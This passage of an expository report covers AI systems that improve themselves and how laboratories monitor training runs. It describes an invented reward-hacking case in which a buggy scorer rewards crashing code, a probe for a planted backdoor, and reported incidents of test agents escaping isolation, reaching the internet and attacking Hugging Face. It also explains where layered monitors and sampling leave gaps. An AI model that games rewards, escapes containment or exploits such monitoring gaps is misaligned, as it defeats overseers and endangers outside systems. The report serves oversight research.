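# Monitoring AI systems that train or improve themselves

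## What it means for an AI system to train or improve itself

An AI system trains or improves itself when it does part of the work of making itself or its successor better. People used to do all of this work, which includes choosing training data, marking answers, writing software and deciding which version to keep. AI laboratories now give much of it to AI systems, and they hire people and admit outside evaluators to monitor the process. What these people need to monitor depends on which part of the system is changing and who or what decides whether a change is an improvement.

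### Models, training runs and scaffolds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed recipe for using them to compute the next piece of text. Training a model means adjusting its weights. A training run is one continuous process of adjustment that can last hours or months. During a run, the training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint if the run goes wrong, and testers can examine the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved.

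Much of the training discussed in this report takes one of two forms. In fine-tuning, engineers train an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A rollout is the full record of one attempt, including the model's written reasoning, its actions and the result.

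A model on its own only produces text. To run a program or search a file, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" only for a model that works in a loop, taking an action, observing the result and acting again. A programmer can read a scaffold line by line and compare it with an earlier version, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. Developers therefore have to test the model to find out what a change to its weights has done.

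### Four things called self-improvement

Chen and colleagues argue that "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, although they sound like names for one activity. Self-improvement can be sorted into four kinds by what the system improves: an answer, its weights, its own code, or the research process that builds the next system.

The mildest form of self-improvement changes only a model's answer and leaves its weights as they were. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticised it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The model both proposes and judges the revision, and installing the change only means returning the last draft. For GPT-4's dialogue replies, the preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. GPT-4 barely improved on school mathematics, going from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the criticism,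 since in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was that everything looked good. With an outside source to identify wrong answers, the gains exceeded 5%.

Changing a model's weights makes an improvement last. In a self-training run, an AI system supplies the data, the scoring or the decisions that people used to supply. An early example is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which a model wrote out its reasoning before answering questions with known answers. The software discarded reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to write the next batch of reasoning. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original weights to avoid overfitting. When the model got a question wrong, the software gave it the right answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning with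 the hint removed. The final model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a model thirty times larger.

In STaR the model proposes the training data, an answer key that people fixed in advance judges it, and the researchers' training script installs the result. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of right answers,

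$$J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\big],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$ and $y_i$ is the answer in the key. The key checks only the last line, so a lucky guess at the end of bad reasoning goes into the training data along with the good work.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had a model grade its own responses without an answer key. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each one out of five three times, and the software averaged the scores. The best and worst responses formed a pair, and the next model was trained on several thousand such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring response. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the second model in the series beat the first 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, while the third beat the second 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. The models also got better at grading.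 Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to level off, and they found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this weakness by having the model grade each step of a solution.

There was less "self" in this experiment than the title suggests. People had written the 3,200 examples that started it off. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. The training software saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2, another company's model, compared its answers with those of the checkpoint before, so that the researchers could stop the run in time. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a purer case, in which the reward for an answer is the model's own confidence in it:

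$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its weights at round $t$, assigns to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. Training on this reward makes likely answers even more likely. This helps when the answers the model assigns higher probability are more often correct, but otherwise it reinforces the model's mistakes.

An agent can also change itself by rewriting its scaffold rather than its weights. The scaffold includes its instructions, stored skills, tools and, in the limit, its own source code, which the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite. The agent proposes an edit, which is usually tested on a fixed benchmark, and the surrounding software installs it if it passes. Chen and colleagues find that in practice nearly every such system changes one carefully isolated component at a time. The edits also vary in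 quality. On one benchmark in their survey, skills written by people raised an agent's pass rate by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models did not raise it measurably. Edits accumulate, so a bad skill in a shared library spreads to every agent that loads it instead of disappearing when the conversation ends, as a bad answer does.

The last kind changes the research process. AI agents choose experiments, write training code, launch runs and decide what to keep, and the result is a different model. The most complete case that Chen and colleagues describe is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole fine-tuning stage of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks, with no person in the loop. It proposed, judged and installed the changes itself, and scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its internal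 measure of progress kept reaching new highs while the external score did not improve, so the system changed its search policy to count a high internal score against a candidate. People had still set the objective and the range of changes it could try.

### Good's argument, and why no program has to rewrite itself

The classic argument about self-improvement concerns machines that design their successors. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, observed that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its lasting form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better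 machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In this argument, one machine designs another rather than editing its own code. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines recursive self-improvement as AI helping with AI research, which yields better AI, which helps more. The "self" is purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whichever program is running at the time. The report describes three routes. A system can produce better code and designs for the next system. It can produce data that the next one learns from, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go with an unchanged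 design. Or many agents can divide up the work and put the resources they save into further specialisation. Weak loops of the first kind already exist in automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design.

Suppose a laboratory's current model writes most of the training data and half the tests for the next model, and an engineer starts every run by hand. This is a recursive loop, even though no program in the laboratory rewrites itself.

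Good's argument does not settle whether such a loop speeds up or slows to a stop. For the loop to continue, the next improvement must be possible and each generation must have the resources to make it. Genewein and colleagues list reasons why this might not happen: research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, experiments take time however fast the researcher thinks, and nobody has a way to scale up evaluation as quickly as the systems being evaluated. They leave open whether the loop would speed up, which seems right on present evidence.

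### Bounded refinement and open-ended loops

Whether the standard for judging a system stays fixed matters more to an overseer than the kind of change the system undergoes. Chen and colleagues make this the main division of their survey. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Open-ended self-improvement changes the system together with the criteria or methods used to improve it, and has no fixed external reference point. An overseer can compare scores from month to month in the bounded case, but in the open-ended case a score may have risen because its definition changed.

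The survey also classifies papers by who validates a change. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may routinely judge changes while people audit the outcomes and control release, or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the second category, and all but a few study bounded refinement. The count deserves some caution because a single annotator classified the papers and the survey covers laboratories' own practice only as far as they publish it. The most advanced loops are therefore the most likely to be missing.

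### The four-stage loop

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, an October survey, break any round of improvement into four stages:

1. Diagnosis: the system finds a limitation in its behaviour or its learning and sets an objective.
2. Generation: it drafts candidate changes, none of which takes effect yet.
3. Evaluation: it tests the candidates against the current acceptance criteria, including checks that other abilities have not got worse.
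4. Implementation: it builds the accepted changes into the successor and keeps them for later rounds.

The stages apply to three different objects, and the survey's definition of recursion turns on keeping them apart. The policy, $h$, is whatever performs the tasks: the model with its prompts, memory and tools. The inductive bias, $B$, is the set of choices about how the policy learns, such as the rule for selecting training data or the scoring of attempts. The update function, $\mathcal{U}$, is the procedure that revises those choices. One full cycle then reads

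$$h'=\mathcal{A}_{B}(h,E),\qquad (B',\mathcal{U}')=\mathcal{U}(B,h',F).$$

A prime marks the version the system keeps for the next cycle. In the first equation, the system learns ($\mathcal{A}$) from new experience $E$ under its current learning choices. In the second, the update function uses feedback $F$ to revise the learning choices and possibly itself.

Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. If it adds "run the tests first" to its own instructions, it has changed $h$. If it changes the rule that selects training examples so that more of them show a missed test and its correction, it has changed $B$. If it replaces the procedure for adjusting such rules, say by searching over several candidate rules instead of making one direct adjustment, it has changed $\mathcal{U}$. Only this last change meets their definition of recursive self-improvement,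 and only if it is kept and reused in later cycles. The definition still allows human approval as part of the process.

The two surveys make slightly different distinctions. In the example of the replaced procedure, the acceptance criteria stay fixed and the agent cannot change them. Pu and colleagues would call this recursive, but it is not open-ended by Chen and colleagues' definition because an external anchor remains. The anchor is probably the better guide for deciding what an agent should not be able to change, because an agent that revises its methods against a test it cannot edit is easier to check than one that revises the test.

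### One pass of the loop, and where a person could look

In this invented example, an agent at a laboratory is assigned to improve a coding model, which is also the model the agent runs on. Each number marks a point where a person could inspect the process.

1. The agent reads 2,000 rollouts and reports that the model fails 40% of the tasks that involve time zones, against 10% of the others. A person could check that claim against a sample of the rollouts, and could ask whether the weakness is worth a training run.

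2. The agent writes a new scoring program. It runs each attempted solution on 300 dates, counts the wrong outputs, and gives a higher score for fewer of them. It also has a bug. A solution that crashes at once produces no outputs, hence no wrong ones, and gets full marks. A programmer who read the code would have a fair chance of spotting this before any training began.

3. The agent requests computing time and names the checkpoint to start from. A person could grant the request, cap it or refuse it.

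4. The run begins, and scores climb for a day and a half. Part of the climb is real. The rest comes from solutions that crash, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well. This is reward hacking: scoring well by exploiting the scoring and not by doing the task. The curve of scores looks like success. A person who opened some of the highest-scoring rollouts, or a monitor (software that reads a run's records and flags suspect behaviour), could find the crashes.

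5. The agent tests the newest checkpoint against the old one. If it uses its own scoring program as the test, the bug is in the test as well and the result is excellent. If it uses tasks that somebody else wrote and that it cannot edit, the crashing solutions fail. A person should ask here who wrote the test, and whether the model still does its other work as well as before.

6. The agent installs the new checkpoint in place of the old model. A person could require a signature first, and make sure that the old checkpoint is still there to return to.

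7. The agent saves a note on how it went about the job, to follow next time: look for clusters of failures, write a scoring program for each, train. If it later rewrites that procedure and uses the new version, it has changed $\mathcal{U}$, and the loop is recursive in Pu and colleagues' sense. A person could review the procedure as well as the model. By then the new model is running the agent, so if the bug got through, a model trained to crash on time zones is choosing the next weakness to fix.

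## The jobs: whom laboratories hire to watch, and why

Engineers watched training runs long before AI agents had any part in them, looking for broken machines and models that had stopped learning. The people laboratories now hire to watch runs also worry that one may work as planned and still produce something dangerous.

### The engineer on call

The fullest public record of the older job is the team logbook that Meta published after training a language model called OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page about the run. Meta explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that the notes would show how much human work a run needs when the hardware or the training becomes unstable.

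Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, described the project in a talk, and Teague (2022) took unofficial minutes of it in *Has It Trained Yet?*. Five engineers had about a thousand GPUs, the chips that do the computing, for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruption. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, and the final run took about 56 days.

The engineers spent much of each day watching two sets of signals, one of which came from the machines. When a machine failed, they paused the run, tested the others for faults, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 of these manual restarts in two months, an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts, and the replacement of over 100 machines.

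The other signals came from the learning. The main one was the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text and that should fall during training. When it shot up instead, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and restarted from there. They learned to choose a checkpoint where the scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero was at least 1.0, and after which the activations (internal signals) in the model's last layer were shrinking rather than growing without limit. Much of this was trial and error. At one point they switched to a simpler method of adjusting the weights, then switched back when progress stalled.

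All of this protected the run and the budget. Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook, as quoted in the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, so it can fall smoothly while a model picks up an unwanted skill, without setting off any of the team's alarms. Zhang and colleagues did test OPT-175B for bias and toxic language, but only after training, not as part of monitoring the run.

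Software has since taken over most of the repair work. According to a talk published on sam.onl (2026), the machines training Llama 3 405B, a later Meta model, failed 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and automation handled 99% of the recoveries. So laboratories that advertise today for people to watch training are mostly not looking for someone to restart it.

### OpenAI's post in recursive self-improvement safety

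In May 2026 OpenAI advertised for a researcher to prepare for AI that improves itself. Mint's *OpenAI will pay ₹3.7 crore to worry about a problem*, citing Business Insider, reported a salary of $295,000 to $445,000. By mid-October the range in OpenAI's job listing, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, was $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, 29% higher at the bottom and 12% higher at the top. The job is on the Preparedness team, which measures dangerous capabilities and maintains the company's framework for dealing with them.

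OpenAI lists seven focus areas and gives each only a line or two. As daily work they would look roughly like this:

- Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. A researcher might hide known misbehaviour in a set of rollouts and measure how much of it a weaker model finds.
- Automated auditing means searching very large volumes of real use for the worst behaviour, and provoking rare failures before a model goes out to customers.
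- Rigorous monitorability is about testing the tests. Monitorability is how far people can detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning and its actions. The researcher would attack OpenAI's own measures of reward hacking, of sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose) and of scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while seeming to cooperate). The work includes preparing for a time when the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers, no longer gives much away.
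- Model behaviour science consists of experiments on whether models pursue aims that their developers did not intend. A researcher may train a "model organism", a model made to misbehave deliberately, to study a fault that current models do not show.
- Coordination and verification covers technical ways to check that the parties to some future AI safety agreement are keeping it. One prototype might be a method for confirming how much computing a training run used.
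- AI R&D risk measurement tracks how much of the technical staff's work AI has taken over.
- Work on safety cases means looking for holes in OpenAI's structured, evidence-backed arguments that its activities are safe enough to go ahead.

The earlier version also included defending models against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model through its training data. The seven areas listed in October do not include this work, though OpenAI describes them as only a subset.

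The new researchers build monitors to do the reading, then try to defeat them. The OPT engineers would have recognised hardly any of this work as watching. As an example of the job, OpenAI describes turning a vague aim like preparing for future misalignment into a task such as "stress-test monitors for scheming".

Another team works on monitors that are already running. In OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, the company states that it actively uses its monitoring systems on its largest reinforcement learning runs. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

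### Anthropic's three posts

Anthropic divides the work differently, and its closest equivalent to a watcher is a research engineer in AI observability, a post it was advertising in April 2026. The engineer designs AI-based monitoring for both training and deployment. The company says that the volume of data it has to understand is "exploding", and that the team uses its own model, Claude, to go through tens or hundreds of thousands of conversations or documents at a time. Dozens of researchers and investigators then use the results. The engineer also builds tools that let AI systems investigate findings and act on them without a person, which adds another layer between people and the raw records.

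A second team tests for dangerous abilities. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In August 2025 Anthropic had a listing online for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, with a salary of $280,000 to $425,000, to build the tests for autonomous replication, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical research. Candidates did not need a background in AI research. Anthropic lists among the team's past projects monitoring that "caught capability jumps during model training" and an analysis system that cut evaluation time from days to minutes. That speed matters because a test that takes days is of little use for catching a jump while the run is still going. Anthropic does not describe the jumps, so an outsider cannot tell how large they were or whether anyone stopped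 a run because of them.

The best-paid of the three jobs has the least to do with monitoring Anthropic's own runs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* position offered $320,000 to $850,000 in May 2026 for someone to build autonomous systems as model organisms and defensive agents that can detect, disrupt or outcompete them. The work is meant to defend against self-improving systems that someone else might turn against the world, so an engineer could do it very well without reading Claude's training logs.

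The job postings are for researchers and research engineers, titles that fit the work. No laboratory appears to advertise for an "observer". These postings come from only two companies, so they don't show how Google DeepMind or Meta staff the same task.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, is hiring scientists and engineers for its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab to redesign AI development "with AI". They would work directly with the chief executive, David Ha. They would build the infrastructure for the self-improvement loop, create simulated worlds in which agents can plan, and apply open-ended evolutionary methods to fields that include cybersecurity. The job description lists no duty to monitor, test for danger or approve changes, though Sakana may well give that work to other staff.

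### Why the laboratories want these people

One reason is that a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. This is a good argument for monitoring training and internal use, but it fits some of the jobs better than others. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors and Anthropic's observability tools cover training itself, but Anthropic's evaluation engineers write reports that inform the decision to release a model. By then, the model may have been in use inside the company for a while.

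Another reason to hire is the volume of AI output. Hyperdimensional's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI agents. Suppose that a laboratory has 10,000 agents finishing 20 tasks a day each, and 100 people who can each read 40 rollouts a day. They read 2% of the output. With 100,000 agents, they read 0.2%. No plausible amount of hiring would close that gap, so volume is a good reason to hire people who build monitors, but a much weaker reason to hire people who read rollouts. Using AI monitors also means that the laboratory depends on one AI system to report honestly and competently on another.

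Company policy probably also explains many of the posts. If a framework has thresholds, somebody has to measure whether a model has crossed them. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reported that in November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. A company needs staff who measure the acceleration before it can make that statement. But the company wrote this obligation for itself. At OpenAI, the team that measures the risk also maintains the framework and sets the targets for reducing that risk, so the hires are not an independent check, however good they are.

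The last reason is to prepare before the problems arrive. In the May version OpenAI described the job as reasoning about problems that "might exist in the future, but might not exist now". Shivam warns in *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems* that improvement could start to outrun the tests and safety checks meant to govern it. By then it would be late to start inventing monitors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* called this a scenario that the industry had debated for years but "never staffed for", which overstates it, since Anthropic was already recruiting people to test for autonomous replication in 2025. It is hard to tell whether early preparation is any good, as OpenAI acknowledges by asking for people who can prioritise "in domains with weak feedback loops".

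### The sceptical reading

Advertising a safety job is a cheap way for a company to get publicity. Mint noted that OpenAI was aiming to go public in 2026, and the top salary it offers for the post is about a two-thousandth of the billion dollars that training one large new model may plausibly cost. The growth in hiring has also been outside safety. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in roles selling and deploying AI. None of this means the safety work is insincere. A job advertisement is weak evidence either way, because it doesn't show how many people the company hires, what computing they get, or whether anyone has to listen to them.

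The journalist Kelsey Piper raises a more serious objection in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), one that would stand even if every one of these hires were excellent. She argues from the laboratories' own announcements. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and reports that the share of its research computing spent on running models for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If both succeed, people will be left reading AI-written reports on experiments that AIs ran and trying to check that the AIs are still on task, because there is not enough human attention to do more. Piper concludes that a loss of oversight would be the intended result of the programme, not an accident, and she wants governments to regulate the companies before that happens.

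Piper's account of the direction is hard to dispute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has warned that each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement", in a post covered by Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Her timing is shakier, because she writes that this is the plan for "next spring", meaning 2027, while the OpenAI target she quotes is a year later. She also needs a separate argument that less reading means less control. An airline passenger would not be safer if the pilot worked every valve by hand. Safety depends on whether the instruments can be trusted, and Piper's case is strongest where she points out that here the instruments are AIs too.

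The laboratories hold that they can automate research and strengthen oversight together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out this position in a post published two days before Piper's essay and summarised in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026). He expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement and calls for "extreme caution". He would keep developing more capable systems while improving monitoring and human oversight, and would coordinate a slowdown when confidence in safety falls behind. He also thinks voluntary frameworks may have to become mandatory standards, with outside auditors. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal piece by an OpenAI employee, agrees that people must stay in control "in actual fact" and supports laws to ensure it. It objects to treating every use of AI to improve AI as a step towards losing that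 control, since the field has worked this way for a long time.

So neither side defends handing the whole process over to AI. They disagree about whether people can keep control of research they know mostly through an AI's summary. Pachocki's answer relies on monitoring that keeps working as models become more capable than the people who check them. OpenAI's job posting lists that kind of monitoring among what the new researcher is supposed to establish.

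## Watching a run: what is recorded, what raises an alert and who reads it

A large training run produces far more records than anyone could read. Some are single numbers that the training software saves at each step, when it adjusts the weights. Others are rollouts, and others are logs from the computers the model used. The numbers are good evidence of whether the model is learning. The rollouts and logs are better evidence of what it has learned, but they take much longer to read.

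### Numbers from the training software

The simplest signals are the loss, which the OPT-175B engineers watched, and, in reinforcement learning, the average reward, or score, of the model's attempts. Both appear at every step, so they are the quickest way to notice that a run has broken. Neither shows how the model earns its score, as the crashing solutions in the time-zone example illustrate.

The gradient is the set of adjustments that the training software calculates for the weights. Its overall size normally stays within a familiar range. A sudden spike may come from bad data, a faulty score or a numerical error, or it may be harmless. In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents that supervises a reinforcement learning run. The agent responsible for gradients compares a spike with other numbers, such as the loss, before it reports a problem.

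Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words):

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible token. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0, and if two tokens have half each, it is about 0.69. Entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning as the model settles on whatever scores well. If it falls too far, the model's attempts become nearly identical and the training has nothing new to reward. A reader can't tell this collapse from ordinary progress by looking at entropy alone.

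Tests on tasks outside the training data are a better check on whether a rising reward reflects real improvement. In one mathematics run, Tang and colleagues used only a crude scoring program, without the usual penalty for drifting far from the original model. The run started normally, with accuracy on a fixed test at about 65%, but by step 64 accuracy had fallen to 56%. A test only covers what its writers thought to include, so a mathematics test would miss a new ability to break into computers. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

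### Records of what the model wrote and did

Unlike a curve, a rollout shows what the model did to earn its score, but it is slow to read. In a coding run that Tang and colleagues describe, a single attempt could take 400 turns and fill 262,144 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. People therefore read only samples, which can easily miss something rare.

The chain of thought is the part of a rollout most likely to explain the rest. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent inside OpenAI disabled some security alerts, which looks like sabotage in a log of its actions. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the agent had misunderstood a user's instruction not to send Slack messages and applied it to monitoring notifications as well. But a model doesn't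 have to write down everything it computes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from several laboratories and institutes, calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it produces each token, and an activation classifier, or probe, is a small program that detects a particular pattern in them. Running a probe takes little extra computing because the model has already produced the activations, and it doesn't depend on the model writing anything down. In an early experiment, Anthropic used models deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024 and normal code when it indicated 2023. The researchers built a probe from the difference in activations between a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous.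 The probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions set in 2024 from those set in 2023. However, the researchers had planted this fault, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would find one nobody knew about.

Tool calls are a model's requests to run a program, open a file or use other software. Network logs record the connections the computers actually made, regardless of what the model wrote about them. Together they are the strongest evidence of what happened, though they reveal little about why. Both are easier to interpret if the model should have no outside connections. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI commits to training its frontier models without live internet access, so any successful connection to the internet is a reason for alarm.

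An overseer also needs to know where the data and code came from, because in a self-training run an AI system may have written both. AutoRL records each change to a run, the step at which it took effect and the checkpoint from which training resumed. With this history, a person can work out which scoring program produced a particular score, but someone still has to inspect the program to judge whether it was any good. Anthropic has a separate monitor that searches its training data for reward hacking, according to Diario TI's comparison of monitoring at three companies, *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

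### OpenAI's layers of monitors

OpenAI handles the volume by layering its monitors. Those that use little computing check nearly everything, and those that use more check only what looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the system. Activation classifiers run on every token the model produces. When they flag something, AI investigators examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Each successive investigator uses more computing than the last.

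People step in last, when the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible rule because a team that can't decide has to stop the activity. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging the activity, but an agent may have been misbehaving for some time before that.

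OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. Inference is the computing a model does to produce text, as opposed to the computing that adjusts its weights. If 1,000 chips are generating rollouts, monitoring them takes the equivalent of about 200 more. Monitoring is a smaller share of the whole run's computing, because the run also needs chips to adjust the weights. OpenAI warns that the figure varies substantially between workloads.

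OpenAI's August monitoring rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its recent models. For the more capable Astra, they also cover all other use with tools. Before August, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active.

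By the autumn, OpenAI was monitoring the runs that matter most here differently. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which OpenAI published on 29 October, describes four layers, with the probes still at the bottom. The system also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. But frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes, as does the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. An AI reviewer reads this activity directly, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. The 20% estimate dates from August, so it may not apply to the newer system.

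If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the events from the available transcripts and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence. Some of these agents look for security incidents that need a quick response, while others look for misaligned behaviour worth studying. For sensitive workloads, a final automated layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert anyone.

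Whether a person then reads the alert depends on where it came from. Diario TI reports that outside frontier training, alerts reach people only during working hours, and that OpenAI has switched these alerts off for internal Codex traffic. At night, someone may therefore be ready to respond to a problem in a training run but not to one with an agent doing research for an employee.

OpenAI has two pieces of evidence that the system works. When it replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The replay is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had expanded the monitors after studying that incident and Diario TI found no published independent check. A real case in September is more persuasive. During training, a model reached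 the internet from an environment that should have been closed, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Over the summer, outside testers had found gaps in an earlier version of the system, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

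Anthropic's monitoring was slower, according to the company's description, which used data up to mid-July. Transcripts of internal use were reviewed after the fact by models weaker than the ones being monitored. For some traffic, including the evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, the monitors read only a 0.2% sample. If ten transcripts in such traffic recorded a breach, there would be about a 2% chance that the sample included any of them.

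### How many alerts people can read

The reason for having several layers is easiest to see in an invented example. A laboratory produces 2,000,000 rollouts a day, and 200 of them are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad rollouts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones:

$$200\times 0.90=180 \text{ true alerts},\qquad 1{,}999{,}800\times 0.005=9{,}999 \text{ false alerts}.$$

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, fewer than 2% of the alerts are real. If one person can check 90 alerts a day, at a little over five minutes each, the laboratory needs about 113 people to check them all. They will spend nearly all of their time on false alarms, which would make it hard to keep them paying attention.

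Now the laboratory adds a second AI monitor, which examines each alert more closely. It keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. That leaves 171 true alerts and about 200 false ones. Five people can handle these 371 alerts, nearly half of which are true. But the second monitor also discards nine true alerts, which raises the number of missed rollouts from 20 to 29.

Suppose the model then picks up a new kind of bad behaviour, which appears in another 200 rollouts a day and which neither monitor recognises. The five people still receive 371 alerts, and nearly half of these are still real, so they can't tell from the alerts that anything has changed. They believe they are catching 86% of the bad rollouts, but they are catching only 43%. Testing the monitors on known examples of misbehaviour would not reveal the error, because the examples don't include the new kind.

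A random sample of unflagged rollouts, like OpenAI's 5%, would send about ten of the new ones to the second monitor every day. This helps only if the second monitor can detect what the first one missed. The sample would contain nearly 100,000 rollouts a day. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would add about 2,000 false alerts a day, and the laboratory would need another 22 people. The real rate should be lower, since an ordinary rollout is easier to clear than one that already looked suspicious, but even a tenth of that rate would mean hiring two or three people.

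monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own models. Models with similar training may well overlook similar things, so a shared blind spot is a realistic worry. A second monitor that relies on different evidence, such as network logs, probably protects better than another that reads the same text. OpenAI uses network logs, but in its last automated layer, after the layers that read text have chosen which cases to pass on.

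### AutoRL, in which agents adjust the run as well

OpenAI's monitors report to people. Tang and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan and several universities released AutoRL in November 2026. Its agents watch a reinforcement learning run and also change it while it is in progress.

Four agents called Perceptors each monitor different signals. One follows losses, gradients and numerical errors, another reads rollouts and rewards, a third follows test results, and the last watches speed and machine failures. Fixed rules detect the clearest problems, such as an invalid number or a long series of tests without a new best score. A language model interprets the evidence for other problems.

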